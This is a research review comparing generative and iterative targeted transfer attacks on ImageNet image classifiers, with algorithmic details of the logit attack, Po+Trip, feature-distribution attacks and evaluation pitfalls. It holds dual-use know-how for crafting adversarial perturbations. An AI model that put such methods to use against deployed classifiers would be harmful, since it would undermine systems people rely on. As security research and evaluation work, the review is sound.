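# Controlled comparisons of generative and iterative targeted transfer attacks on image classifiers

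## What is being compared, and what a fair comparison must hold equal

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most research on attacking classifiers uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes such as goose, cannon and street sign. For each picture, a classifier trained on ImageNet computes one raw score, called a logit, for each of the 1,000 classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If z_t is the logit of class t, the probability of that class is p_t = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_j), where the sum runs over all the classes. The classifier returns the class with the highest logit.

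Small changes to an image's pixels can change a classifier's answer. An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker computes for this purpose, usually too faint for a person to notice. This is easy for an attacker who has access to the classifier. An attacker without access to it, the victim model, can compute the perturbation on a different classifier, the surrogate model, and hope that the altered image fools the victim too. It often does, and this is called transferability. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, put the share of altered images that transfer anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

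An untargeted attack succeeds when the victim gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the victim gives the wrong label the attacker chose. The targeted success rate is the share of altered images that get the chosen label. Targeted success is strictly harder. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* that many directions of change, even random ones, work for an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack needs a specific one. In the 2017 competition that Kurakin and colleagues organised, the best untargeted entry fooled the submitted defences 78% of the time, and the best targeted entry succeeded 40% of the time. Even the 40% overstates targeted transfer, because the winning team saw none and aimed at several well-known public models instead.

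### The basic iterative attack

The attacker first picks a loss J, a number that is small when the surrogate favours the target class t. Starting from the original picture x, the attack then repeats one update:

x′ ← clip(x′ − α · sign(∇J(x′, t)))

The gradient ∇J gives the rate at which J changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so every pixel value moves by the same small step α in the direction that lowers J. The clip function then keeps each value within the perturbation budget ε of its original. This budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

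If ε = 16, a pixel's red value of 120 must end up between 104 and 136, however long the attack runs. A red value of 250 must end up between 234 and 255, because an ordinary image file can't store a value above 255. With α = 2, eight steps in the same direction reach the limit of 16, so an attack of 300 steps can't change a value by more than an attack of 10 can. The attack uses the extra steps to work out which of the roughly 268,000 values in a 299 × 299 colour picture to raise, which to lower, and by how much.

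### Two families of attack, and the dispute between them

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides transfer attacks into optimisation-based and generation-based methods. Optimisation-based attacks, also called iterative attacks, run a loop like the one above separately for every picture. They need only a surrogate and the picture. Most research on them modifies the loop, for example by adding momentum to keep the direction of the updates steadier, randomly resizing the picture at each step so that the perturbation does not fit the surrogate too closely, or choosing a different loss. Nothing carries over from one picture to the next, so the thousandth picture takes as much computation as the first.

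The other approach is to train something for the target class in advance and reuse it. A generative attack trains a network, the generator, that turns any picture into an altered version in a single forward pass. Training takes a lot of computation, but the attacker can then alter any number of pictures with little computation for each. The best-known targeted example is TTP (Transferable Targeted Perturbations), which trains one generator for each combination of surrogate and target class by matching altered pictures to real pictures of the class. Newer generators, such as the one by Liu, Peng and colleagues, serve many target classes at once. The feature-distribution attack (FDA) has features of both families. It trains small classifiers to recognise the target class in the surrogate's inner layers, one for each combination of layer and class, and then uses them to guide an ordinary iterative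 loop.

*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021), which introduced TTP, reported much higher success rates than the iterative attacks of the day. With VGG19 as the surrogate and WideResNet as the victim (two standard ImageNet classifiers), TTP reached the target 32.63% of the time and the best iterative attack 2.01%, hence the paper's headline figure of "16× better". That pair was unusually hard, and the gap narrowed to fourfold (81.64% against 19.43%) from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, which both use skip connections.

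Naseer and colleagues ran the older attacks at their default settings, which understated what those attacks could do. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) observed in *On Success and Simplicity*, whose 2021 revision covers TTP, that researchers typically stopped targeted iterative attacks after 20 steps or fewer. This habit came from untargeted attacks, which converge faster than targeted ones. Zhao, Liu and Larson ran their targeted attack for 300 steps with the logit loss, which is the negative of the target's logit, and reached 75.9% on the ResNet50-to-DenseNet121 pair, against 79.6% for TTP. This narrowed the gap from fourfold to about four percentage points. Because they changed the loss as well as the number of steps, the improvement cannot be attributed to the extra steps alone.

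Although *On Success and Simplicity* is widely known, *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) still attributes the popularity of generative attacks to their "better transferability". In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) warn that comparisons across categories may mislead because the methods are not mutually exclusive, and recommend comparing attacks within the same category. That is sensible advice for testing whether a new loss function helps, but it is less useful for deciding whether training a generator is worth the effort, because that decision involves comparing two categories.

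### The test images and the two target protocols

Most of the experiments use the same 1,000 pictures, which Kurakin and colleagues released as the development set of the 2017 competition. They collected pictures that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a trained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. Each picture is 299 × 299 pixels and comes with its true class and an assigned target class. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on human viewers, rejects the set partly because some of the pictures carry watermarks or look edited, and because they are all the same size, unlike real pictures. Neither flaw obviously favours one family of attack over the other.

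The set's size is a more practical limit. At a success rate near 50%, 1,000 images give a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a lead of one or two points in a single column of a results table is very weak evidence that one attack is better.

In the random-target protocol, each image has its own target, drawn from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. This suits iterative attacks, which can aim at any class without preparation, but is a poor fit for TTP, which would need 1,000 separately trained generators to cover every class.

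The ten-target protocol avoids this by pushing every image towards each of ten fixed classes and averaging the results. The classes are grey owl, goose, French bulldog, hippopotamus, cannon, fire truck, Model T, parachute, snowmobile and street sign. Naseer and colleagues took these classes from earlier work on FDA and used two versions of the protocol. One, following the FDA experiments, uses only 450 source images per target, all from the other nine classes. The other uses all 49,950 images in the ImageNet validation set that do not already show the target. Zhao, Liu and Larson applied the all-classes version to the 1,000 competition images when comparing their attack with TTP.

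### What has to stay equal

A controlled comparison holds equal the perturbation budget, the surrogate model and its weights, the victim models, the target classes, the degree of convergence, the compute, the extra data and the defences. Each of these can change a result by more than the difference between two attacks.

A fair comparison must give every attack the same budget, ε. The 2017 competition varied ε between 4, 8, 12 and 16, and most later work has settled on 16. A ranking at 16 may not hold at 8, where there is less room to paint in a visible pattern of the target class. Even at the same ε, attacks can change an image by different amounts. An attack that pushes every pixel to the limit alters the image more than one that pushes only a few, and *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that it may transfer better for that reason alone. Rounding is a smaller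 problem. Attacks compute with fractions, but image files store whole numbers, so Wang and colleagues recommend saving the altered images as ordinary files before testing them.

The success of a transfer attack depends heavily on the surrogate. In the experiments of Zhao, Liu and Larson, the same 300-step attack on DenseNet121 succeeded 72.5% of the time from ResNet50 and 13.2% from VGG16. A model's name does not fully identify the surrogate, because models with the same name can have different weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Wang and colleagues point out that the popular torchvision library has replaced its ResNet weights with more robust ones. Results for "ResNet50" in two papers may therefore come from different networks.

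The choice of victims can similarly skew a comparison, because any attack will look strong if most of them are close relatives of the surrogate. The victims' preprocessing also matters. Deployed classifiers often resize and crop images first, but many papers skip this step. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, included it and found that a basic untargeted attack became slightly weaker, with the victims' average accuracy rising from 86.16% to 87.79%. The effect is small, but applying this preprocessing to only one of two attacks would make the comparison unfair.

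Some target classes are much easier to hit than others, so an average over ten classes depends a good deal on which ten are used. Naseer and colleagues report that TTP, transferring from ResNet50 to VGG16, succeeded 94.9% of the time for hippopotamus and 56.7% for grey owl. The way targets are assigned also affects results for iterative attacks. From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, the 300-step attack scored 72.5% with one assigned target per image and 75.9% with the ten fixed targets.

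A fair comparison runs iterative attacks to convergence, the point after which more steps no longer raise success on the victims. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a review of 164 attacks, ran one targeted iterative attack for longer than the usual 40 steps, and its success rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. An attacker cannot judge convergence from success on the surrogate, which reached 100% almost immediately. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for targeted attacks on six commercial models that handle both images and text. Going from 100 to 300 steps raised average success from 69.5% to 85.5%, and going to 500 brought no further gain. Step size and momentum need the same care, and *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) finds that researchers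 often overlook them. Generators must also be trained to convergence, with enough passes through the training images.

Attacks given the same number of steps can use different amounts of compute, because one step of an elaborate attack can take as much compute as several steps of a simple one. Suya and colleagues compared two iterative attacks that performed about equally well at 100 steps each, with the slower one slightly ahead. The other ran nearly twice as fast and performed better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images. They argue for holding running time equal instead. Even that is incomplete when comparing generative with iterative attacks, because a generator does most of its computation in training, so a fair estimate of its compute per image depends on how many images the attacker means to alter.

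Of the things a fair comparison should hold equal, extra data differs most between methods. TTP trained each generator on 50,000 source pictures and 1,300 pictures of the target class, and FDA needs labelled pictures to train its small classifiers. A plain iterative attack uses none of this. Equalising the data would turn one of the methods into a different method, so a comparison should report the extra data each method uses next to its success rate. Both families also benefit from data in a less obvious way, because in nearly all of these experiments the surrogate and the victim were trained on the same dataset.

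*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) briefly describes five defences that recur in recent tests. Adversarial training (AT) trains the victim on attacked pictures. Randomised smoothing (RS) combines the victim's predictions over many noisy copies of the picture. HGD, NRP and DiffPure try to clean the picture before the victim classifies it. HGD and NRP use networks trained for the purpose, while DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model. The result of a comparison can depend on which defence is used. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, TTP reached its target on 57.8% of pictures against HGD but on only 0.2% against adversarial training, where most of the other targeted attacks also scored close to zero.

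## Why iteration count and loss function changed the baseline

Of the conditions that a fair comparison must hold equal, convergence changed the standing of iterative attacks the most. The old baselines stopped too early and used a loss that soon stops improving, and many also left out the technique that helps targeted attacks most. The logit attack of Zhao, Liu and Larson fixed all three problems.

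### One step of the logit attack

The attack repeats these operations, usually 300 times per picture:

1. With probability p, resize the current picture to a random size and pad it with zeros, placing the padding at random.
2. Feed the result to the surrogate and compute the gradient of the loss, −z_t, with respect to the original pixels.
3. Smooth the gradient by replacing each value with a weighted average of the values around it.
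4. Add the smoothed gradient G to a running total g, using g ← μ·g + G/‖G‖₁. Here μ sets how much of the old total to keep, and ‖G‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in G.
5. Update the picture as in the basic iterative attack, with g in place of the gradient.

In *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, Weng, Luo and Li (2024) give typical settings of p = 0.7, μ = 1, a smoothing window five pixels wide, and enlargement from 299 pixels a side to at most 330. With μ = 1, early gradients count as much as late ones.

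The running total is the momentum term. Smoothing is a shortcut for averaging the gradient over many slightly shifted copies of the image, and its inventors designed it to attack adversarially trained models. Random resizing comes from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), which also tried rotation and flipping and found that resizing with padding transferred best.

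Zhao, Liu and Larson tested momentum, smoothing and resizing, separately and together, on a targeted attack with the older cross-entropy loss. Momentum alone or smoothing alone barely improved on the original poor results. Resizing alone improved them substantially, and all three together worked best.

The likely reason is that a targeted perturbation has to contain something that an unseen model will classify as the target, such as a goose. If the picture always reaches the surrogate at the same size and position, the attack can settle on a pattern that works only at that alignment. When the size and position keep changing, gradients that depend on the alignment tend to cancel over many steps, while gradients that raise the goose logit at every size add up. Smoothing also averages over shifts, but it uses the same shifts at every step. Momentum steadies the direction without making it more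 accurate, though an untargeted attack can do without that accuracy.

This matters for the older comparisons because most early attempts at targeted transfer used momentum alone. Zhao, Liu and Larson note in their preprint that the FDA experiments never tested random resizing by itself. The TTP experiments did, and resizing performed well even after only a few steps.

### Why cross-entropy stops improving

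Cross-entropy is the standard loss for training classifiers, and most iterative attacks inherited it. It is the negative logarithm of the target's probability. With the softmax formula written out, it becomes

L = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σ e^(z_j)

The derivative with respect to z_t shows how strongly this loss pushes on the target's logit. The first term contributes −1. The second contributes e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_j), which is p_t again. So

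∂L/∂z_t = −1 + p_t

The logit loss, −z_t, leaves out the softmax, so its derivative is −1 whatever the probability.

| Target probability p_t | Target's lead over a single rival, in logits | Cross-entropy gradient | Logit-loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | −0.01 | −1 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | −0.0001 | −1 |

Raising the surrogate's target-class probability, p_t, from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the target's logit lead over the other classes, but it cuts the cross-entropy gradient a hundredfold. Because p_t gets close to 1 early in a 300-step attack, cross-entropy provides almost no gradient for most of the run.

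Once the surrogate returns the chosen label, pushing the image further toward the target class doesn't improve success on the surrogate, but it helps on the victim, whose boundary for that class lies elsewhere. Zhao, Liu and Larson found that attacks with both losses always succeeded on the surrogate, while the logit loss gave the target a much higher confidence and rank on the victim.

This account is incomplete because the update uses only signs, so a gradient of −0.0001 should work as well as −1. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (2020) offers an explanation based on momentum. If gradients shrink as the attack proceeds, the large early ones dominate the running total and successive updates become too similar, which the paper calls "noise curing". This explanation applies only when gradients are added at their original size, as in the algorithm in *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and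 colleagues, 2025). The formula in step 4 divides each gradient by its own size before adding it, which cancels the shrinkage.

The gradients of the two losses also differ in direction. The logit loss uses only the target class's logit, while cross-entropy also lowers each non-target class's logit in proportion to that class's probability on the surrogate. Late in the run, this mostly lowers the logits of the few non-target classes that the surrogate ranks highest, and the victim may rank others higher.

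A steady gradient alone doesn't make a loss effective. The C&W loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, is the gap between the highest rival logit and the target logit, and its gradient doesn't fade either unless the attacker caps the gap. But from ResNet50 it did 20% worse on average than the logit loss, according to the preprint, and early in the run it did worse even than cross-entropy. Zhao, Liu and Larson suspect that lowering the rival logits interferes with raising the target logit. This can't fully explain the result, because the calibrated losses described below also lower the rival logits, and from ResNet50 they do at least as well as the logit loss.

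### The Poincaré-plus-triplet loss

*Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* had already proposed a cure for shrinking gradients, the Poincaré-plus-triplet loss (Po+Trip). It rescales the surrogate's logits to a vector u inside a ball of radius 1 and places the target class, v, almost on the ball's surface. The distance between them is

d(u, v) = arccosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Near the surface, the bracketed terms in the denominator approach zero, which greatly stretches distances. The gradient therefore grows as the attack nears the target, whereas the cross-entropy gradient would shrink. The triplet term adds a penalty until the logits point more towards the target class than towards the original class by a set amount. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* reported success rates 8% higher on average than other methods.

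Zhao, Liu and Larson argue that the growing gradient causes overcorrection. Near a minimum of the loss, an attack needs small moves, and large ones can carry it past the minimum. They expect this overshooting to be worst when the attack uses several very different surrogates at once, because the loss then changes less smoothly between similar images. In their test with such an ensemble, Po+Trip sometimes performed worse than plain cross-entropy.

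The evidence for overshooting is thin. Because α is fixed, a larger gradient can't lengthen a pixel's step. At most, it can make the newest gradients dominate the running total, and only if the code adds them without normalizing them. Smaller steps should reduce overshooting, but when Zhao, Liu and Larson varied α between 1 and 5, larger steps generally did slightly better. Their preprint's explanation for the poor ensemble results was that the loss's published settings didn't suit a harder test. In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that the margin between the target logit and the others also levels off under Po+Trip, only slightly later than under cross-entropy, which suggests that Po+Trip only delays the original problem.

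### Results after 20, 100 and 300 steps

Zhao, Liu and Larson ran all three losses with the same momentum, smoothing and random resizing, so only the loss and the number of steps varied. They used the random-target protocol and ε = 16. Each cell gives the targeted success rate in percent after 20, 100 and 300 steps.

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 → DenseNet121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 26.7 / 53.0 / 54.7 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
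| ResNet50 → VGG16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 18.8 / 34.2 / 34.4 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 |
| ResNet50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 2.9 / 6.0 / 5.9 | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4 |
| DenseNet121 → ResNet50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4 | 10.1 / 14.7 / 14.7 | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7 |
| DenseNet121 → VGG16 | 7.7 / 10.8 / 10.9 | 6.7 / 8.3 / 7.7 | 13.5 / 35.3 / 38.7 |
| DenseNet121 → Inception-v3 | 1.9 / 3.3 / 3.5 | 2.1 / 3.0 / 2.7 | 2.7 / 6.9 / 7.6 |
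| VGG16 → ResNet50 | 0.7 / 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.8 / 0.5 | 3.3 / 8.7 / 11.2 |
| VGG16 → DenseNet121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.7 | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2 |
| VGG16 → Inception-v3 | 0 / 0.1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.7 / 0.9 |
| Inception-v3 → ResNet50 | 0.6 / 2.1 / 2.4 | 0.6 / 2.0 / 2.5 | 0.8 / 1.6 / 2.9 |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9 | 0.8 / 3.1 / 3.3 | 1.2 / 2.8 / 5.3 |
| Inception-v3 → VGG16 | 0.7 / 1.6 / 2.0 | 0.5 / 2.1 / 2.0 | 0.7 / 2.2 / 3.7 |

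When attacks are transferred from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, the three losses are within 2.6 points of one another at 20 steps. With 1,000 images, that gap is weak evidence of any difference. At 300 steps, the best and worst losses are 30 points apart. A researcher who stopped at 20 steps could reasonably have concluded that the choice of loss hardly matters.

The same row separates the effect of the step count from that of the loss. Switching from cross-entropy to the logit loss at 20 steps adds 2.4 points, while keeping cross-entropy and going from 20 to 300 steps adds 15.7. Making both changes adds 45.6 points, far more than the 18.1 points from adding the separate gains. Extra steps help mainly when the loss keeps improving the attack, and the logit loss has little advantage over cross-entropy without them.

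Even 300 steps may be too few for the logit attack. For transfer from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, its success rate rose 9.2 points between 100 and 300 steps, compared with only 3.2 for cross-entropy. From Inception-v3 to DenseNet121, the logit attack's success rate nearly doubled over the same interval, though from a very low base.

The main result has held up well. Weng and colleagues (2023) repeated the ResNet50-to-DenseNet121 test five times and got averages of 42.7% for cross-entropy and 71.8% for the logit loss. Zeng and colleagues got 44.9% and 70.0% after 200 steps.

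The logit loss also outperforms Po+Trip in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, though the published averages, 14.8% and 11.6%, understate the difference. They include the surrogate, ResNet50, where Po+Trip scored 100% and the logit attack 57.2%. Without it, the logit attack averages 11.2% and Po+Trip 4.3% across seven ordinary victims and five defences. The 57.2% is strange because the logit attack succeeded completely on the surrogate in the original experiments. Something in the benchmark's setup, perhaps the newer ResNet weights, seems to weaken the attack, so the benchmark's ranking of the losses is more informative than its absolute numbers.

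### A ranking that reverses with more steps

Attackers can also use several surrogates at once, averaging over them with equal weights. A common test of this approach uses three models from the Inception family and three ResNets. Each model in turn is the victim, and the other five are the surrogates. This test is easy because some surrogates are closely related to the victim, as the other two ResNets are to ResNet101.

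After 20 steps, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy on all six victims, averaging 56.8% against 51.6%. After 100 steps, it trailed on all six, averaging 84.4% against 87.7%. The original evaluation of Po+Trip used few steps and an easy ensemble of this kind, the conditions under which it beats cross-entropy.

The easy ensemble also doesn't show the advantage of the logit loss, which averaged 88.1% after 100 steps, about the same as cross-entropy. Zhao, Liu and Larson therefore built a harder test from ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGG16 and Inception-v3, again holding out one model at a time, so that no surrogate had an architecture closely similar to the victim's. The logit loss performed best on this test by a large margin. The ranking of the losses can also change with how unlikely the target class was for the original image.

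However, Po+Trip doesn't always gain less from more steps than cross-entropy does. With ResNet50 as the only surrogate, Po+Trip still led cross-entropy by 12 points on DenseNet121 after 300 steps, but with DenseNet121 as the surrogate, it trailed on every victim model.

### Where 300 steps are not enough

The logit attack remains weak for at least half of the pairs in the table. It reaches at most 13.2% when VGG16 is the source model, 5.3% when Inception-v3 is the source, and 9.4% when Inception-v3 is the victim. With cross-entropy loss, transfer from VGG16 to DenseNet121 ends at 0.1%, the rate expected from choosing randomly among 1,000 classes.

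Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest that ResNet50 and DenseNet121 make better surrogates because of their skip connections, which pass a layer's output directly to later layers. Inception-v3 may be hard to attack because of its unusual design, which has filters of several sizes side by side and two auxiliary classifiers. They tested neither idea and left the low success rates against Inception-v3 to future work.

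Part of the problem was how the attack resized its images. Weng, Luo and Li compared the original transformation with a variant called RDI, which shrinks the enlarged and padded image back to its original size. With ResNet50 as the surrogate and the logit loss for 300 steps, RDI raised success on Inception-v3 from 9.2% to 30.7%, and on DenseNet121 from 72.3% to 81.3%. So the low rate against Inception-v3 was not a general limit of iterative attacks. RDI helped much less with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, raising success on DenseNet121 from 5.0% to 7.0%.

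*The Scissors Effect* (2026) finds that resizing can reduce transfer when the surrogate is adversarially robust. In Weng and colleagues' experiments with a lightly adversarially trained ResNet50, switching to RDI raised success on Inception-v3 from 55.3% to 62.4% but lowered it on VGG16 from 65.3% to 59.7%.

### Logit calibration

*Logit Margin Matters* later offered an explanation for why cross-entropy stalls. Weng and colleagues tracked the logits of 50 images during an attack on ResNet50. Under cross-entropy, the logit margin (the target's lead over its rivals) rose sharply in the first few steps, then levelled off at around 10 as all the leading logits fell together. The margin kept growing under the logit loss.

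Their remedy keeps cross-entropy but divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. If cross-entropy stalls at a margin of 10, with T = 5 it should not stall until the margin reaches 50. In the earlier example with one rival, raising the margin from 0 to 9.2 shrinks the ordinary cross-entropy gradient 5,000-fold, from 0.5 to 0.0001. With T = 5, the gradient falls less than fourfold, from 0.1 to about 0.027.

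This makes the logit loss a special case. When T is very large, the softmax gives all 1,000 classes nearly equal probabilities, and the pushes away from the rivals almost cancel out. What remains is the gradient of the logit loss divided by T, and the division makes no difference to an update that uses only signs. Ordinary cross-entropy (T = 1) and the logit loss are therefore two points on one scale, and the best setting may lie between them. Weng and colleagues measured success on DenseNet121 after 300 steps:

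| Loss | From ResNet50 (%) | From VGG16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 42.7 | 0.3 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 67.7 | 1.6 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8 | 7.8 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0 | 11.7 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 74.3 | 13.8 |
| Logit loss | 71.8 | 13.9 |

T = 5 beats the logit loss by six points from ResNet50, but reaches little more than half the logit loss's rate from VGG16. An attacker who can't test on the victim has no obvious way to choose T for a new surrogate.

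To avoid choosing T, Weng and colleagues also tried dividing the logits by the current gap between the two highest ones. The rescaled gap is then always 1, so the target's probability can't rise above 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, and the gradient never vanishes. This margin-based version scored 76.5% from ResNet50 and 14.5% from VGG16 in the same test. An angle-based version, which aligns the surrogate's final features with the target class's weights, scored 77.2% from ResNet50 and 0.5% from VGG16. Combining the angle-based version with T = 5 gave the best result from ResNet50, 82.4%, but only 2.3% from VGG16.

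The best temperature depends on the input transformation as well as the surrogate. With a transformation that renders the image onto random 3D objects, T = 5 beat the logit loss when VGG16 was the surrogate too, averaging 41.9% against 37.7% over nine models. The same temperature also helps when training a generator with cross-entropy.

In later tests, calibration gave a small advantage at best. The 2024 follow-up by Weng, Luo and Li used RDI and averaged results over sixteen models. Setting T = 5 raised success from 34.8% to 37.3% with ResNet50 as the surrogate and from 24.2% to 25.5% with DenseNet121, but made practically no difference with Inception-v3. The follow-up also introduced a normalised version that accounts for the spread of the logits. This version reached 37.8% with ResNet50, but it fell slightly below the logit loss on all four surrogates when the attack also averaged gradients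 over darker copies of the image.

Other groups found smaller differences between calibration and the plain logit loss. Zeng and colleagues compared the logit loss with calibration, which they label "Margin", averaging over four victims after 200 steps. Calibration averaged 39.9% against 38.6% for the logit loss from ResNet50, and 6.8% against 7.7% from VGG16. The differences were even smaller from the other two surrogates. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer gain for calibration with a lightly adversarially trained ResNet50, 82.3% against 78.6% on DenseNet121, but practically none on VGG16 or Inception-v3. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, calibration averaged 14.5% and the plain logit loss 14.8%. Neither group reports T = 5 separately, so the evidence for its six-point lead from ResNet50 to DenseNet121 comes from the original experiments.

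## Feature-distribution attacks against the logit attack

Zhao, Liu and Larson also concluded that simple iterative attacks outperform FDA, which uses classifiers trained on the surrogate's inner layers. Their evidence is a single experiment on images with no perturbation budget. The published results at ε = 16 are more mixed.

### How FDA works

An image classifier processes a picture in layers, and each layer's outputs are called features. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) trained a small network for each combination of layer and target class. Each network takes the surrogate's features at that layer and returns the probability that the picture shows the target class. They trained these networks on ImageNet pictures and kept the surrogate's weights fixed. The method shares the abbreviation FDA with the Feature Disruptive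 Attack, a different method introduced in *FDA* (2019).

To attack a picture, FDA cuts the surrogate off after layer l, attaches the small classifier for target t, and runs the usual loop of signed steps with momentum. The best version looks for an altered picture x′ that maximises

p_l(t | x′) + η · ‖F_l(x′) − F_l(x)‖₂ / ‖F_l(x)‖₂

Here p_l is the small classifier's probability and F_l(x) is the features at layer l. The first term makes the features resemble those of the target class. The second rewards any movement away from the original picture's features, relative to the size of those original features.

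Although the weight η is only one millionth, the second term raised the success rate of ResNet50-to-DenseNet121 transfer from 12.6% to 24.3%. This is probably because FDA raises p_l by minimising −log p_l, which has the same fading gradient as cross-entropy. Once p_l is very close to 1, even a tiny second term can determine the direction of the next step.

FDA's success depends heavily on the choice of layer. It peaked at a layer in the middle or later part of the surrogate, before the output, and the best layer was the same for every victim, so an attacker can find it by testing on any other model. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that early layers do not yet represent the concept of a class, while the last layers process it in ways specific to one model. FDA still performed poorly with weak surrogates. At the best layer, average success was 34% from DenseNet121 and 18% from ResNet50, but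 2.3% from VGG19.

### Adding layers and cross-entropy

Single-layer FDA was much better at removing the correct label than at producing the target label. In a second set of experiments, attacks transferred from ResNet50 made DenseNet121 misclassify 90.3% of images, but only 19.4% were classified as the target. The features resembled the target class in the middle layers, but this resemblance dropped sharply in the last few.

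Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, therefore applied the loss at N layers at once and added the surrogate's ordinary cross-entropy loss, L. The multi-layer attack maximises

(1/N) · Σ [p_l(t | x′) + η · D_l] − γ · L

where the sum runs over the chosen layers, D_l is the relative change in features from the earlier formula, and γ is 0.0001. To choose the layers, they found the best single layer, then the layer that helped most alongside it, and so on. The gains levelled off at five layers. These are the targeted success rates from ResNet50 to DenseNet121 at ε = 16:

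| Layers attacked | Without cross-entropy (%) | With cross-entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 28.4 | 51.7 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 55.2 |
| 4 | 38.1 | 57.3 |
| 5 | 38.6 | 57.9 |

Adding cross-entropy to the single-layer attack gained 20.9 points, slightly more than the 19.2 points gained by attacking four more layers. The cross-entropy term needs no extra training, but each added layer needs a new classifier for every target class. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes takes 4,000 classifiers for four layers and 5,000 for five, each trained on 8,000 batches of 64 examples. Choosing the layers takes more classifiers, because the search covered 14 candidate layers in ResNet50 and 16 in DenseNet121. Each new surrogate model also needs its own set of classifiers.

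### The baselines in the FDA experiments

Both papers ran every attack for 10 steps at ε = 16. The first compared FDA with three iterative attacks: a basic one with a random start, the momentum attack that won the 2017 competition, and the Activation Attack, which pushes the features towards those of one image of the target class. The second used the momentum attack with and without the skip gradient method (SGM), which changes how much of the gradient flows through skip connections.

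None of these baselines used random resizing or the logit loss. From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, the momentum attack reached 3.0%, or 4.5% with SGM, while five-layer FDA with cross-entropy reached 57.9%. FDA with one surrogate usually outperformed the momentum attack even when the momentum attack used up to five.

FDA's nineteenfold lead depends on a very weak baseline. In tests by Zhao, Liu and Larson, plain cross-entropy with resizing, smoothing and 20 steps reached 26.9% on the same pair. The test images differ, but against this result FDA's lead is only about twofold, even though the cross-entropy attack ran for far fewer than 300 steps.

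FDA's results also look worse in the TTP paper than in the original FDA paper. For ResNet50 to DenseNet121 at ε = 16, Naseer and colleagues list 21.0% for single-layer FDA, 48.3% for multi-layer FDA and 84.4% for TTP, using the smaller version of the ten-target protocol. They give the same 48.3% for the opposite direction, DenseNet121 to ResNet50, and the figure does not appear in Inkawhich and colleagues' tables. With random targets, Inkawhich and colleagues reported 57.9% and 50.1% for the two directions. The change of protocol may explain the lower numbers, but the repeated 48.3% could also be a copying error.

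### The unbounded rematch

Inkawhich and colleagues had not released their code for FDA, so Zhao, Liu and Larson could not run the attack themselves and had to compare their results with FDA's published figures. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020) had already asked whether the code would be available and marked the work as not reproducible.

Almost all of those figures came from 10-step attacks. The exception was a test on "distal" images, which start as random noise and can change without limit. There, Inkawhich and colleagues ran each attack for 200 steps on 4,000 images, each with a random target. Zhao, Liu and Larson ran their three losses in the same setting. They kept resizing and smoothing but left out momentum, which makes results worse on such images. The surrogate is ResNet50 throughout:

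| Attack | Source of the figures | DenseNet121 (%) | VGG16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no resizing or smoothing | Inkawhich and colleagues | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Four-layer FDA with cross-entropy | Inkawhich and colleagues | 65.8 | 48.1 |
| Cross-entropy | Zhao, Liu and Larson | 69.3 | 54.1 |
| Po+Trip | Zhao, Liu and Larson | 88.1 | 67.8 |
| Logit | Zhao, Liu and Larson | 84.1 | 74.2 |

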